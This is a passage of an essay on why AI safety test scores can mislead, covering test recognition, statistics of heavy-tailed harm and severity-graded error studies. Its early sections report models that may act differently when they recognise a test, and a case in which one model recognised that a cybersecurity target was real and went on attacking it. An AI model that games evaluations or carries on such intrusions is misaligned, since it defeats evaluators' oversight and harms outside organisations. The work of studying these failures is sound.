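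Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, and did not examine whether models act on it. The evidence on that question is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* also cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, in which adding or removing such reasoning had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models, whose parameters are public. The two results may be compatible, since they involve different models and kinds of behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, so a high detection score does not establish that a model behaves differently when tested.

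Testers often check whether a model recognises a test by reading its reasoning, where they usually find little sign of it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), the rate of flagged recognition stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open-weight models and found no sign of recognition in at least 93.9% of each model's responses. Yet a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six. The probe's readings had little relation to what the models wrote. Either the models recognise more than they mention, or the probe picks up some other difference between test questions and everyday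 chats.

Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. That was a sound decision. Test recognition is especially damaging if it helps dangerous systems pass a safety test. In the earlier example, where one system in ten had a hidden fault, a pass was reassuring only if most faulty systems failed, but faulty systems that recognize the test might nearly all pass.

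A model can also behave worse when it recognises a test. Li and colleagues note that it may misbehave because it believes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. If that belief is false, the misbehaviour could do real harm.

### Harm that no item scored

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, the models had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access. But the models could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner.

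Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The incidents occurred in six runs, beginning in April. In the most serious case, a model gained access to several hundred rows of a company's data. Neither Anthropic nor its partner had known about the open connection, and the two organisations Anthropic had reached had not noticed the intrusions.

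The score in such an exercise records whether the model found the hidden information. It does not count harm to an outside company, because the designers assumed that no outside company was involved. The isolation that should have limited the possible harm had failed without anyone noticing. More items or more runs would not have corrected the score, and would have given the models more chances to do damage.

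Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this isn't a valid estimate of the rate of such harm in ordinary use. The models' tasks were to attack something, and they ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked this behaviour, and it considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

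That fairly describes how the incidents began, but the models also differed in what they did next. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. Still, the transcripts gave reviewers information about the models' conduct that the scores could not have provided.

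### Repaired faults and faults not yet found

Defenders of testing can reply that people know about all these problems because testers looked for them. Epoch corrected its benchmark, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, and Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day its review found the first suspicious transcripts. OpenAI adds that faults have recently become easier to find because better models can help inspect the items. Each repair should lower the chance that a test is invalid, and a field that publishes its errors deserves more trust than one that reports none.

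A flaw in a safety argument also does not necessarily mean there is danger. Ord and colleagues describe the safety report for an American particle collider, which put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. The collider ran for five years before two researchers noticed that the report had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without accounting for the absence of anyone to observe its destruction. Their corrected analysis gave an even lower limit, less than one in a trillion per year.

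Repaired tests can still have faults. SWE-bench Verified was a repair of an earlier test, and three experts had reviewed every item in it, yet both it and its recommended replacement had similar faults. Reviewers also disagree with one another. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physics PhD students re-examined 250 questions on which graders had rejected a model's answer, and attributed each rejection to an error by the benchmark, the grader or the model. On the 196 questions that two people reviewed, they disagreed 56 times, and 22 of those disagreements were about whether the model had made the error.

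Both the physics review and the audit of SWE-bench Verified mainly checked answers that had failed. This is an efficient way to find items that mark good work as wrong, but it will miss items that let bad work pass. In a safety test, the most dangerous faults are likely to be among the passes, which people have less reason to check. A grader may have labelled a harmful response safe, or a model may have behaved well only because it recognised the test.

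A standard way to estimate how many faults remain in a benchmark is to compare what two reviewers find independently. Suppose one finds 20 faults and the other finds 15, including 10 that the first also found. The second reviewer found half of the faults that the first one did, so their 15 are probably about half of all the faults, which suggests a total of 30. Together the two have found 25, so about five are left.

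The method counts only faults that both reviewers could have found. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the AI agents and the engineers both examined 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged. Comparing their findings cannot show how many faults the filter missed in the other 445 tasks. Two reviewers of a hacking exercise would also have missed the open internet connection if both had checked only the questions and the answer key.

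Ord and colleagues recommend supporting a conclusion with independent arguments, so that one still holds if another fails. Suppose two tests each imply a one-in-a-million risk, and each has a 1% chance of being invalid for unrelated reasons. The chance that both are invalid is one in 10,000, and if the risk in that case is 1%, the overall risk is about one in 500,000. But if a single cause also has a one-in-500 chance of invalidating both tests, it alone contributes a risk of one in 50,000. A model's ability to recognise when it is being tested could be such a cause, and a third test of the same kind would not remove it.

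## Thin-tailed and heavy-tailed quantities

Even a valid test can give a badly wrong average if the quantity it measures is heavy-tailed and the sample includes none of the extreme cases. Taleb places thin-tailed quantities, whose averages settle quickly as the sample grows, in an imaginary country called Mediocristan, and heavy-tailed ones in another called Extremistan.

In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Nassim Taleb illustrates thin-tailed quantities with height and heavy-tailed ones with wealth. If two people picked at random have a combined height of 4.1 metres, most likely both are about 2.05 metres tall, not one 4 metres and the other 10 centimetres. If they have a combined wealth of $36 million, the most likely split is about $35,999,000 and $1,000.

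Height belongs to Mediocristan, where no single case can noticeably change the average of a large sample. If someone 2.7 metres tall joins a thousand people who average 1.7 metres, the average rises by a millimetre. Wealth belongs to Extremistan. If someone with $10 billion joins a thousand people who average $100,000, the average rises to about $10 million.

### How fast a tail fades

The tail of a distribution is the part that covers its extreme values. Statisticians classify tails by how quickly the chance of an extreme falls as its size grows, and the dividing line is the exponential curve. If losses follow this curve and average m, the chance of a loss above x is:

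P(X > x) = e^(−x/m)

If losses follow an exponential curve with mean m, the chance of a loss above x is e^(−x/m). One loss above 2x is as likely as two independent losses above x, because e^(−2x/m) is the square of e^(−x/m). The tail of a bell curve falls faster, so two large results are far more likely than one that is twice as far from the average. The chance that two independent results both lie more than three standard deviations above the average is about 1.8 in a million, while the chance that a single result lies more than six above it is about one in a billion. Heavy tails fall more slowly than any exponential curve, so one loss above 2x is usually more likely than two above x when x is large.

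Most heavy-tailed distributions in practical use are subexponential. If X₁ and X₂ are independent losses with the same distribution as X, this means that as x grows:

P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) → 2

When x is very large, the sum of two losses exceeds x about as often as at least one of them does. The same is true of any fixed number of losses, so when their total is enormous, it is almost certainly because the largest one is enormous. Taleb points out that this rules out ordinary insurance with uncapped claims, because an insurer needs its bad years to come from many claims rather than one.

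A power law is a subexponential distribution with an especially slow tail. Its simplest form is the Pareto distribution, which for a minimum loss of 1 is:

P(X > x) = 1/x^α

In one of Taleb's illustrations, one person in 250 has more than $2 million, one in 1,000 has more than $4 million and one in 4,000 has more than $8 million. Each doubling of the threshold divides the number of people above it by four, so 2^α = 4 and the tail exponent α is 2. A smaller α means a heavier tail. Other power laws approach this pattern only in the tail, apart from a factor that changes very slowly.

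Taleb's distinction between thin-tailed and heavy-tailed quantities is not always sharp. The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve, is subexponential but not a power law. Taleb observes that it behaves like a thin-tailed distribution when its spread is small and like a very heavy-tailed one when its spread is large.

The exponent α also determines whether a power-law quantity X has a finite average. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, give the rule that the average of Xⁿ is infinite if α is n or less. The average of X is therefore infinite when α is 1 or less, and the variance, which depends on X², is infinite when α is 2 or less.

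We can see why by dividing the possible losses into bands, from 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on. Losses in each band are twice as large as in the one before but 2^α times as rare, so each band adds 2^(1−α) times as much to the average. With α = 2, each band adds half as much as the last, and the total quickly approaches its limit. With α = 1.1, each band adds 93% as much, so the total is finite but depends on bands of very large losses. With α = 1, every band adds the same amount and the total grows without limit.

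Infinite averages are easy to produce. Chen and Wang do it by dividing 1 by a number chosen at random between 0 and 1. However, not every heavy-tailed quantity has an infinite average. *What’s Hard About Long Tails?*, an online essay, describes an insurer that pays claims of around $5 million once a year and $25 million once a decade, and says its expected loss is infinite. But claims five times as large at a tenth of the frequency imply an α of about 1.4, which gives a finite average.

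### What a sample of 500 misses

Suppose the harm from each of a system's failures follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and α = 1.1. The true average is α/(α − 1), or 11. The worst fraction p of failures contributes a share p^(1−1/α) of that average, so the worst 0.1% contribute 0.001^(1/11), or about 53%.

The worst 0.1% of failures have a severity above about 534. The chance that a sample of 500 failures contains none of them is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. Samples without any of them average about 5.1, less than half the true mean. Including even one can push the sample average far above the true mean, since a failure of average severity for this group would add nearly 12.

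With an exponential distribution, the worst fraction p of outcomes contributes a share p(1 − ln p) of the total, so the worst 0.1% contribute about 0.8%. A sample of 500 misses them just as often, but missing them has little effect on the estimated average.

The largest case in a typical sample of 500 also accounts for more of the total under the power law, roughly 14% when α = 1.1, compared with about 1.3% under an exponential distribution. Real data can be even more lopsided when a calculation raises values to a high power. Taleb examined kurtosis, a common measure of how extreme a set of price changes is, which depends on their fourth powers. A single observation accounted for 94% of the kurtosis in 46 years of silver prices and about 80% in 56 years of the S&P 500 stock index. He puts the largest observation's usual share under a bell curve at about 0.8% over a similar period.

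More data helps, but perhaps too slowly to be useful. For a bell curve, the typical error of an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, uses stable distributions, which sums of power-law quantities come to resemble. When α is between 1 and 2, the error shrinks only in proportion to n^(1/α − 1). The last column of this table uses his formula for exponents in that range and 1/√n for α = 3.

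| Tail exponent α | Variance | Average | Share of the average from the worst 0.1% | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Finite | Finite | 1% | 4 times as much |
| 1.5 | Infinite | Finite | 10% | 8 times as much |
| 1.25 | Infinite | Finite | 25% | 32 times as much |
| 1.1 | Infinite | Finite | 53% | 2,048 times as much |
| 0.8 | Infinite | Infinite | Undefined | No amount is enough |

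Reducing the error to a tenth takes 100 times as much data for a bell curve and 10¹¹ times as much for a heavy-tailed quantity with α = 1.1. In the heavy-tailed case, a test with 500 cases would have to grow to 50 trillion. The law of large numbers still applies, but nobody could run a test that large.

These rates describe large samples, and small samples can be less reliable than the table suggests. Taleb estimates that a Pareto quantity with α = 3 needs 543 observations to match the reliability of 30 from a bell curve, even though its variance is finite. His figures for very heavy tails are rough. For the "80/20" pattern, in which a fifth of the people own four-fifths of the wealth, he says in his paper that more than 10⁹ times as many observations are needed as for a bell curve, and in his book that at least 10¹¹ times as many are needed.

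The average converges slowly, but some other quantities a tester might estimate do not. The share of failures with a severity above 10, for example, settles as quickly as any other pass rate. Taleb recommends estimating α from the sample and calculating the average from it, which uses the pattern of the observed losses to allow for those that have not yet occurred. This is an improvement, but a small error in α can still change the result considerably. An α of 1.2 gives an average of 6, and an α of 1.05 gives 21.

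It also requires knowing that the quantity follows a power law. An extreme value can be strong evidence against a thin tail. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed in 1998, and at least two of its partners blamed a market move of ten standard deviations. The chance of such a move is about one in 10²³ on a bell curve, but Taleb calculates it as one in 203 on a power law with α = 2 and the same scale. As with the coin that landed heads 99 times, the sensible conclusion is that the bell curve was the wrong model. But a sample without extreme values doesn't establish that the tail is thin, since a heavy-tailed quantity produces such samples most of the time.

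### Rare events, heavy tails, long tails and surprises

People often use "tail risk" for four different problems. The simplest is a rare event, such as a system returning a blank page once in 100,000 uses, which does little harm.

A heavy tail of severity concerns how bad failures are when they occur. It doesn't mean that extreme results are common. About 68% of results on a bell curve fall within one standard deviation of the average, but Taleb gives a range of 75% to 95% for heavier tails like those in financial markets. As the tail gets heavier, ordinary days become quieter and the few exceptions become larger, which is one reason a calm record can be misleading.

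Levesque described the problem of the "long tail" of unusual inputs, which are individually rare but significant together. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* gives the example of a self-driving car with 100 subsystems, any six of which might interact to cause a problem. The essay puts the number of places where something could go wrong at 100⁶, or a trillion, so fixing problems one at a time would hardly reduce the total. One commenter replied that having many possible failures doesn't make them likely, and that real cars fail for simpler reasons, such as mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for one riding it.

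In a reply under the essay, its author accepts that most problems of this kind do limited damage individually and matter because there are so many of them. This makes them much easier to measure than a heavy tail of severity. If 10,000 different odd inputs each occur once in a million uses, one of them will occur about once in every 100 uses. A random sample of 500 real uses would contain about five, enough for a rough estimate of their combined frequency, though most of the 10,000 inputs would not appear in the sample. A benchmark whose designers wrote only ordinary questions would contain none of them.

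The fourth problem is an event that nobody had listed, like the tiger attack at the casino. Whether an event is a surprise depends on what people knew beforehand, not on the distribution, though heavy tails make surprises more damaging. Taleb's example is the turkey's death, which surprises the turkey but not the butcher. A system that unexpectedly answers in Portuguese is an unlisted event with trivial consequences, while earthquakes cause heavy-tailed losses but are thoroughly familiar to insurers.

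### Losses that have a ceiling

The most obvious objection to infinite averages is that no real loss is infinite. A disease cannot kill more people than are alive, and an insurer cannot owe more than the sum of its policy limits. Any loss with a maximum has a finite average and variance, so the law of large numbers applies to it.

Chen and Wang accept that the money in the world is finite, but they defend infinite-mean models because these often fit the available data better. A limit on losses far above anything in the data cannot be detected from that data. They list many estimates of α below 1, including 0.6 to 0.7 for both nuclear accidents and losses from cyber risks, and about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, Canada.

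A worked example shows how much depends on the ceiling. Suppose losses follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and α = 0.8, but none can exceed H. The average is then:

[α/(1 − α)] × (H^(1−α) − 1) / (1 − H^(−α))

The average is about 59 if H is a million and about 248 if H is a billion. With the higher ceiling, only about one loss in 63,000 exceeds a million, so a sample of 500 has less than a 1% chance of containing any loss that would distinguish the two cases. To estimate the average, a tester would have to learn the ceiling from some other source.

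The objection is much stronger when the ceiling is low. If the same losses cannot exceed 100, a sample of 500 will usually contain many close to that ceiling, and its average will be fairly reliable. People can sometimes impose such a ceiling, for example by preventing a system that pays invoices from spending more than $100 a day. As long as the limit holds, they don't need to know how likely larger losses would have been without it.

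For ceilings too high to see in the data, Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, propose a method in three steps. First they replace each loss y, which lies between a minimum L and a ceiling H, with a new number that has no ceiling:

z = L − H × ln[(H − y)/(H − L)]

With L = 1 and H = a million, a loss of 1,000 becomes 1,000.5, so the transformation hardly changes ordinary losses. A loss of 500,000 becomes about 693,000, and as a loss approaches the ceiling, its transformed value goes to infinity. They then fit a power law to the largest transformed values using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that models the largest values in a sample and extrapolates beyond them. They reverse the transformation and calculate the average loss, which they call the "shadow mean" because it is not directly visible in the data.

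In the worked example, this method gives averages of about 69 for a ceiling of a million and 286 for a billion. If losses above the ceiling instead count as equal to it, as when an insurer pays up to a limit, the averages are about 75 and 311. Here the height of the ceiling affects the average much more than the choice of method.

The method can produce large corrections. Cirillo and Taleb applied it to war deaths in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) and found a standard deviation about three times the sample's. Using rescaled death tolls for conflicts above 10,000 deaths, Taleb reports a sample average of 9.1 million and a shadow mean of 31.1 million. Cirillo and Taleb later applied the method to pandemics in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), with the world's population as the ceiling.

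The physicist Álvaro Corral objects that nothing justifies this particular transformation. Corral (2020), in *Finite-size scaling versus dual random variables and shadow moments*, kept the exponent from the pandemic paper, 0.617, and tried other ways of ending the tail. Depending on the method, the average toll of a pandemic with over 200,000 deaths ranged from 2.6 million to 25.7 million, and Taleb and Cirillo's formula gave the highest figure. He also found that their formula gives a higher average than simply cutting the tail off at the ceiling, although they had claimed the opposite. The worked example agrees with his finding, as a plain cut-off gives 59 and their method gives 69.

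Corral concludes that trying to calculate such averages is pointless and that people should measure risk in other ways. This may be too strict for someone who needs only a rough lower limit. But his results differ by a factor of about ten, more than the threefold correction for wars, so anyone reporting a shadow mean should give its values under a range of plausible assumptions about how the tail ends.

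Uncapped models can still be useful when losses have a ceiling. Pooling independent losses and sharing them equally normally reduces each member's risk. *Risk sharing for background risk models with infinite mean* (2026) describes how this can reverse when the mean loss is infinite, so that each member's share is more likely than a single loss to exceed any given level. With α = 0.8, an equal share of 1,000 pooled losses is about four times as likely as a single loss to exceed a very high level. An equal share is the average of the 1,000 losses, so a larger sample makes a very high average more likely. Capped losses behave in much the same way as long as their total stays well below the ceiling.

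### Uncertainty about the scale

A thin-tailed quantity can also require a heavy-tailed forecast if people do not know how widely it varies. Suppose daily losses follow a bell curve around zero, and someone estimates their standard deviation at 10. The chance of a loss above 50 is then about one in 3.5 million. But if the true standard deviation is equally likely to be 8 or 12, the chance is much higher. A loss above 50 is almost impossible at 8, but has a chance of about one in 65,000 at 12. Averaging the two cases gives about one in 129,000, which is 27 times the original figure.

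As Ord and colleagues pointed out about estimates close to zero, the errors don't cancel out. The effect is stronger for more extreme losses.

Taleb and Cirillo (2019), in *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails*, extend this to uncertainty about the uncertainty. The estimated size of an error is itself an estimate, which may also be wrong, and so on. With five such layers, each involving an error of 10% in either direction, an event five standard deviations out becomes 146 times as likely as on the original bell curve. (The paper labels this result as the one for errors of 1%, but the arithmetic fits 10%.)

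The size of this effect depends on the errors at each further layer. If they stay the same size, the variance grows without limit as layers are added. If the first error is 20% and each later one is nine-tenths of the one before, the variance rises by only 23%, but the average fourth power of the losses, which is more sensitive to extremes, more than triples. In Taleb and Cirillo's calculation for the bell curve, the average stays the same in both cases, so this kind of doubt alone does not produce an infinite average.

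Doubt about an exponential distribution can produce a full power law. Let λ be 1 divided by the unknown average loss, and suppose someone's uncertainty about λ follows a gamma distribution, a common choice for an unknown positive number, with shape α and rate θ. Averaging over the possible values of λ gives:

P(X > x) = (1 + x/θ)^(−α)

This is a power law with tail exponent α, although the losses would be exponential if λ were known. The result depends on allowing λ to be arbitrarily close to zero, which means giving some probability to an enormous average loss.

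If λ is a single fixed number, the heavy tail reflects only a lack of knowledge about its value, which testing can reduce. By Bayes' rule, each observed loss raises the exponent in the forecast by 1, so after 500 losses the exponent would be α + 500 and the tail would be nearly exponential. But if λ differs between settings, so that each hospital or bank using a system has its own average loss, the losses across all settings actually follow a power law. A tester who collected 500 losses from one hospital would know that hospital's average loss very well, but would still have only one observation of how the average varies between hospitals.

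## Pass rates and the size of harm

Heavy tails hardly affect most safety scores, because the tests mainly record whether a system passes or fails, not how much harm a failure causes. Anyone who needs to know the amount of harm has to find it out another way.

### Taleb's four quadrants

In his essay *The Fourth Quadrant*, Taleb sorts decisions into four quadrants using two questions. The first is whether the decision depends only on something being true or false, or also on how large the effect is. The second is whether the quantity involved is thin-tailed or heavy-tailed.

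| | Thin-tailed quantity | Heavy-tailed quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Only yes or no matters | First quadrant: statistics works very well | Second quadrant: known problems, but few real decisions of this kind |
| Size matters too | Third quadrant: statistics works surprisingly well | Fourth quadrant: do not rely on statistical claims |

Taleb connects the ludic fallacy with the first quadrant, which contains games and laboratory experiments. As an alternative to giving up on statistics in the fourth quadrant, he proposes "clipping tails", which means changing the arrangement so that the largest losses cannot occur. He also treats any quantity with an unknown distribution as heavy-tailed. This is a rule for making cautious decisions, not evidence that the quantity has a heavy tail.

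In *Errors, Robustness, and The Fourth Quadrant*, Taleb (2008) expresses the first question mathematically. If p(x) is the probability of outcome x, a decision depends on the sum of f(x) × p(x) over the outcomes that matter. With f(x) = 1, the sum is the probability of those outcomes. With f(x) = x, it is the expected amount, and each outcome counts in proportion to its size. Someone can then be right 99% of the time and still lose overall, because the losses in the other 1% are so large.

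He illustrates the difference with ratings. A buyer who trusts a mistaken wine rating gets a disappointing bottle, while mistaken credit ratings of complex securities bankrupted banks. He also lists ordinary medicine among the yes-or-no cases and epidemics among those where size matters. A drug that fails one patient usually does no harm to the next, but one infection can lead to thousands.

A pass rate counts every failure equally, with f(x) = 1. If the failure rate is 1%, the score on a 500-item test will typically be off by about 0.4 percentage points, however much harm the failures cause. The score is therefore never in the fourth quadrant, but the decision to trust the system may be, because it depends on the size of that harm.

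People can face both kinds of decision about the same system. A publisher whose editors correct every AI-written summary before printing it mainly needs to know how many summaries will need correcting. If a bank uses the system to approve payments, its insurer needs to know how large the claims might be, and a pass rate provides only part of that information.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose models A and B each fail in 1% of uses. Every failure by A costs 1. Most failures by B also cost 1, but one in 1,000 costs 100,000. The expected harm from one use is the failure rate multiplied by the average severity of a failure:

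A: 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

B: 0.01 × (0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100,000) ≈ 1.01

B does about 100 times as much harm on average, yet both models will score about 99% on a test that represents their use. B's severe failure happens once in 100,000 uses, so a test of 500 items has a chance of 1 − 0.99999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.5%, of including one. Even if it did, the tester would count it as one of the five or so failures expected from either model.

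Even if we recorded the size of the harm from each failure, the recorded harm for the two models would still look alike in 99.5% of tests. In the other 0.5%, B's average harm per item would come out at about 200, roughly 200 times too high.

A developer can also improve a score without making the system much safer. If B's developer halved the failure rate by fixing only minor failures, the score would rise to 99.5% and the expected harm would fall by about 0.5%. Yu and colleagues similarly argue that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm to users, because nobody has established how the two are related.

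Capping the loss from any single failure would reduce B's expected harm far more. If a spending limit, for instance, kept every failure from costing more than 1,000, B's expected harm would fall to about 0.02, only twice that of A.

B's costs are not heavy-tailed in the strict sense, since none can exceed 100,000, but one rare and expensive outcome is enough to make the score a poor guide to the harm. The numbers are invented, though, and a defender of benchmarks can object that in real models the same flaws may cause both small and large errors, so that a model with fewer errors overall also has fewer severe ones. The score would then be useful evidence about severe failures even though it doesn't measure them. Testing this requires grading errors by severity.

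### Grading errors by severity

Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, did this for 21 open-weight models. Each model answered 10,000 AI-written factual questions on eight subjects and at five levels of difficulty. Other AI models graded the answers from 0 (correct) to 4 (largely invented) in steps of 0.5. A wrong middle name scores 1, the wrong year for a major event 2, and a court case that never happened 4.

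To summarise each model's errors, Wang borrowed a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

log₁₀ N(m) = a − b × m

N(m) is the number of errors with a severity of m or more, and the slope b measures how quickly errors become rarer as severity rises. If b is 1, each extra point of severity makes errors ten times rarer. A smaller b means a larger share of errors are severe.

Wang compared all 210 pairs of models. In 85 pairs, the error rates were within 5 percentage points but the 95% confidence intervals for the slopes did not overlap. This count uses what Wang calls human-consensus scoring. With the AI judges' grades alone, there are only 31 such pairs. The lower figure is easier to trust because three human raters graded just 519 answers from 15 of the models, or about 35 per model, which is far too few to estimate the slopes accurately. Wang also mentions a consensus scoring of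 186,521 answers, but the appendix cited for it compares versions of the AI judges' results.

The paper's main example is weaker than it looks. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both answered 58.6% of the questions wrongly, and their slopes of 0.66 and 1.12 suggest that DeepSeek is much more prone to severe errors. But Wang also counted errors with a severity of 3 or more, and found 4,261 per million questions for DeepSeek and 4,260 for Ministral. In the full results, DeepSeek's slope was fitted to errors of 0.5 and above and Ministral's to errors of 2.5 and above, so the slopes describe different parts of the scale. Wang reports that starting the fit at 0.5 would give Ministral a slope of 0.53.

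Elsewhere in the results, Gemma 3 4B got 55.8% of the questions wrong and Llama 4 Maverick got 55.4% wrong. Gemma gave 371 answers with a severity of 3 or more, while Maverick gave only 107 with a severity of 2.5 or more. Gemma made at least three times as many errors of severity 3 or more, at almost the same error rate. One of the two AI judges often failed to return a grade for smaller models, which may have affected Gemma's figures. A pass rate doesn't show this kind of difference. The fitted slopes don't show it either, because their confidence intervals overlap. A slope describes how quickly errors become rarer as severity increases, so two models can have similar slopes but very different numbers of severe errors.

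Wang also tested whether errors on easy questions could predict severe errors on hard ones. Wang fitted a slope to each model's errors at the two easiest levels, then extrapolated to the number of errors with a severity of 3 or more at the two hardest. The predictions were too low for 17 of the 21 models and within a factor of 1.5 of the true number for the other four. They did a little better at ranking the models, but the correlation between predicted and actual numbers was 0.44, and Wang had set 0.75 as the threshold for success beforehand.

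The average slope was about the same for easy and hard questions. The predictions failed because hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity, and it was impossible to tell how many more from the answers to easy questions. A tester who used only easy questions would have some idea which models were worse, but would be too optimistic about nearly all of them.

Severe errors also seem to have different causes from mild ones. When the human raters sorted errors by cause, 71% of the mildest were failures to recall a fact and none were inventions, while 39% of those graded 2 or higher were inventions. This might help explain why mild errors predict severe ones poorly. But only inventions can receive the scale's two highest grades, so part of this pattern follows from how Wang defined severity.

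The grades are rough. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement, the AI judges scored 0.37 individually and 0.55 when Wang averaged two of them, compared with 0.85 for the average of the three human raters. A manual check of 340 answers that the AI judges had graded 2 found that about a third deserved 0 or 0.5. In a smaller check, the judges labelled about five times as many answers severe as a human did. This gap matters more for estimating how often a model makes severe errors than for comparing models.

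Some conclusions also depend on the severity at which the fitting starts. Among 14 models that use all their parameters for every word, Wang found a correlation of −0.56 between size and slope, meaning that larger models had heavier tails. When the fitting started at a severity of 1.5 for every model, the correlation was +0.84, meaning that larger models had lighter tails. Wang argues that both results are real because they describe different parts of the distribution. On this account, as severity rises, larger models' errors become rarer faster at first and then more slowly near the top. That is possible, but someone who had seen only one analysis would have been confident of a conclusion that the other contradicts.

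A scale that stops at 4 also cannot show how a tail behaves far beyond the data. Wang acknowledges this and calls a model's errors "heavy-tailed" if, within the scale, they thin out more slowly than an exponential curve. Seventeen models met this definition, and a pure power law was not the best fit for any of them.

### Differences that disappear with more data

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, shows how easily this kind of analysis can mislead. Four open-weight models each completed 30,000 prompts from a collection designed to provoke offensive text, and a classifier called Detoxify scored each completion's toxicity from 0 to 1. Zhou used extreme value theory to estimate a tail index, ξ, from the scores above a high threshold. The index equals 1/α for a power-law tail, is zero for a tail that decays exponentially, and is negative for a tail with a hard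 upper limit.

Before the main runs, Zhou set five conditions for claiming that two models differ in the shape of their tails:

1. Their average scores must be nearly equal.
2. The averages of their worst tenth of scores must also be nearly equal.
3. Each model must have at least 500 scores above the threshold.
4. The theoretical curve must fit those scores.
5. The estimate of ξ must stay about the same when the threshold moves slightly.

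A pair that meets all five must also have ξ values that differ by more than 0.10 and confidence intervals for ξ that do not overlap.

A pilot experiment showed why the third condition is needed. Zhou tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with and without random noise added to its inputs. With 2,000 prompts, ξ was 0.69 without noise and 0.97 with it, a difference of 0.28. But only 100 scores in each case were above the threshold. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. The curve had fitted well in the pilot, so checking the fit would not have exposed the problem.

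According to Zhou's formula, a standard test needs about 15.7/Δ² scores above the threshold from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ in ξ when both tails are close to exponential. For a difference of 0.10, that is about 1,570 such scores per model. If 5% of scores are above the threshold, each model has to complete about 31,400 prompts.

In the larger run, the estimates of ξ ranged from 0.9 to 1.2, which would indicate extremely heavy tails. But any value of 1 or more implies an infinite average, which is impossible for a score that cannot exceed 1. Many completions scored just below the maximum, and the curve fitted badly for three of the four models. Zhou then replaced each score s with ln(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit. At a stricter threshold, the curve fitted all four models, and ξ was between −0.18 and 0.

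Zhou concludes that the true tails are light, but this holds only on the new scale. For small scores, ln(s/(1 − s)) is almost the same as ln s, and taking logarithms turns a power law into an exponential curve. Taleb and Cirillo's method for removing a ceiling leaves ordinary losses almost unchanged, while Zhou's transformation reshapes the whole distribution. Zhou's result is a good reason to reject the original estimates, but it isn't evidence that the harm done by toxic text is thin-tailed.

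On the new scale, one pair of models met the first four conditions at one of five thresholds and differed by 0.139. The estimate changed too much when the threshold moved, so Zhou rejected that result too. At the threshold used for the final verdict, only one pair was similar enough to compare. The two models differed by 0.095, just below the minimum, and their confidence intervals overlapped. The procedure has only about a 46% chance of detecting a true difference of exactly 0.10, so Zhou reports that no effect was detected, not that none exists.

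Much of *ERRORQUAKE* would not meet these conditions. Only five of its 21 models have 500 errors above the point where the fitting starts, and that point varies from model to model. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Wang's slope takes fewer cases to estimate than Zhou's index. Zhou also asks a different question from Wang, namely whether the shape of the tail adds any information once the average score and the average of the worst tenth are known. Both averages take the size of each score into account, so if the shape adds nothing, that does not mean a pass rate is enough.

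### From a severity grade to a loss

Neither study measured how much harm the errors caused. An invented court case does no damage if the person asking was curious, but a lawyer who cites it could lose a lawsuit. A wrong middle name gets a grade of only 1, yet it could send a payment to the wrong person. The judges in *ERRORQUAKE* did not know who might act on the answers, whether anyone would check them first, or how many people would be affected.

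Detoxify scores are an even poorer measure of losses. Zhou quotes three completions with scores between 0.995 and 0.998. One is a fictional threat of murder, another is a football supporter swearing about his team's results, and the last describes passengers shouting at a driver. The classifier assigns all three nearly the same probability of being toxic, but few people would consider them equally harmful.

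Even perfectly reliable grades would have to be converted into losses, and the conversion can determine whether those losses are heavy-tailed. Suppose Wang's scale had no upper limit and each extra point multiplied the loss by ten. The slope b would then equal the tail exponent α of the losses. DeepSeek's slope of 0.66 would imply an infinite average loss, while Ministral's slope of 1.12 would imply a finite one. If each point only doubled the loss, α would be b/log₁₀ 2, or about 2.2 for DeepSeek and 3.7 for Ministral, and both models' losses would have a finite average and variance.

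Benchmark designers rarely address the size of harm. Yu and colleagues found that 36 of the benchmarks they reviewed distinguish levels of severity, but only 14 of those give a principled justification for the levels. They recommend that designers explain whether the steps between levels are equal, follow a power law or mark the point where harm becomes catastrophic. They point to the established scales for grading injuries in medicine and software vulnerabilities in cybersecurity.

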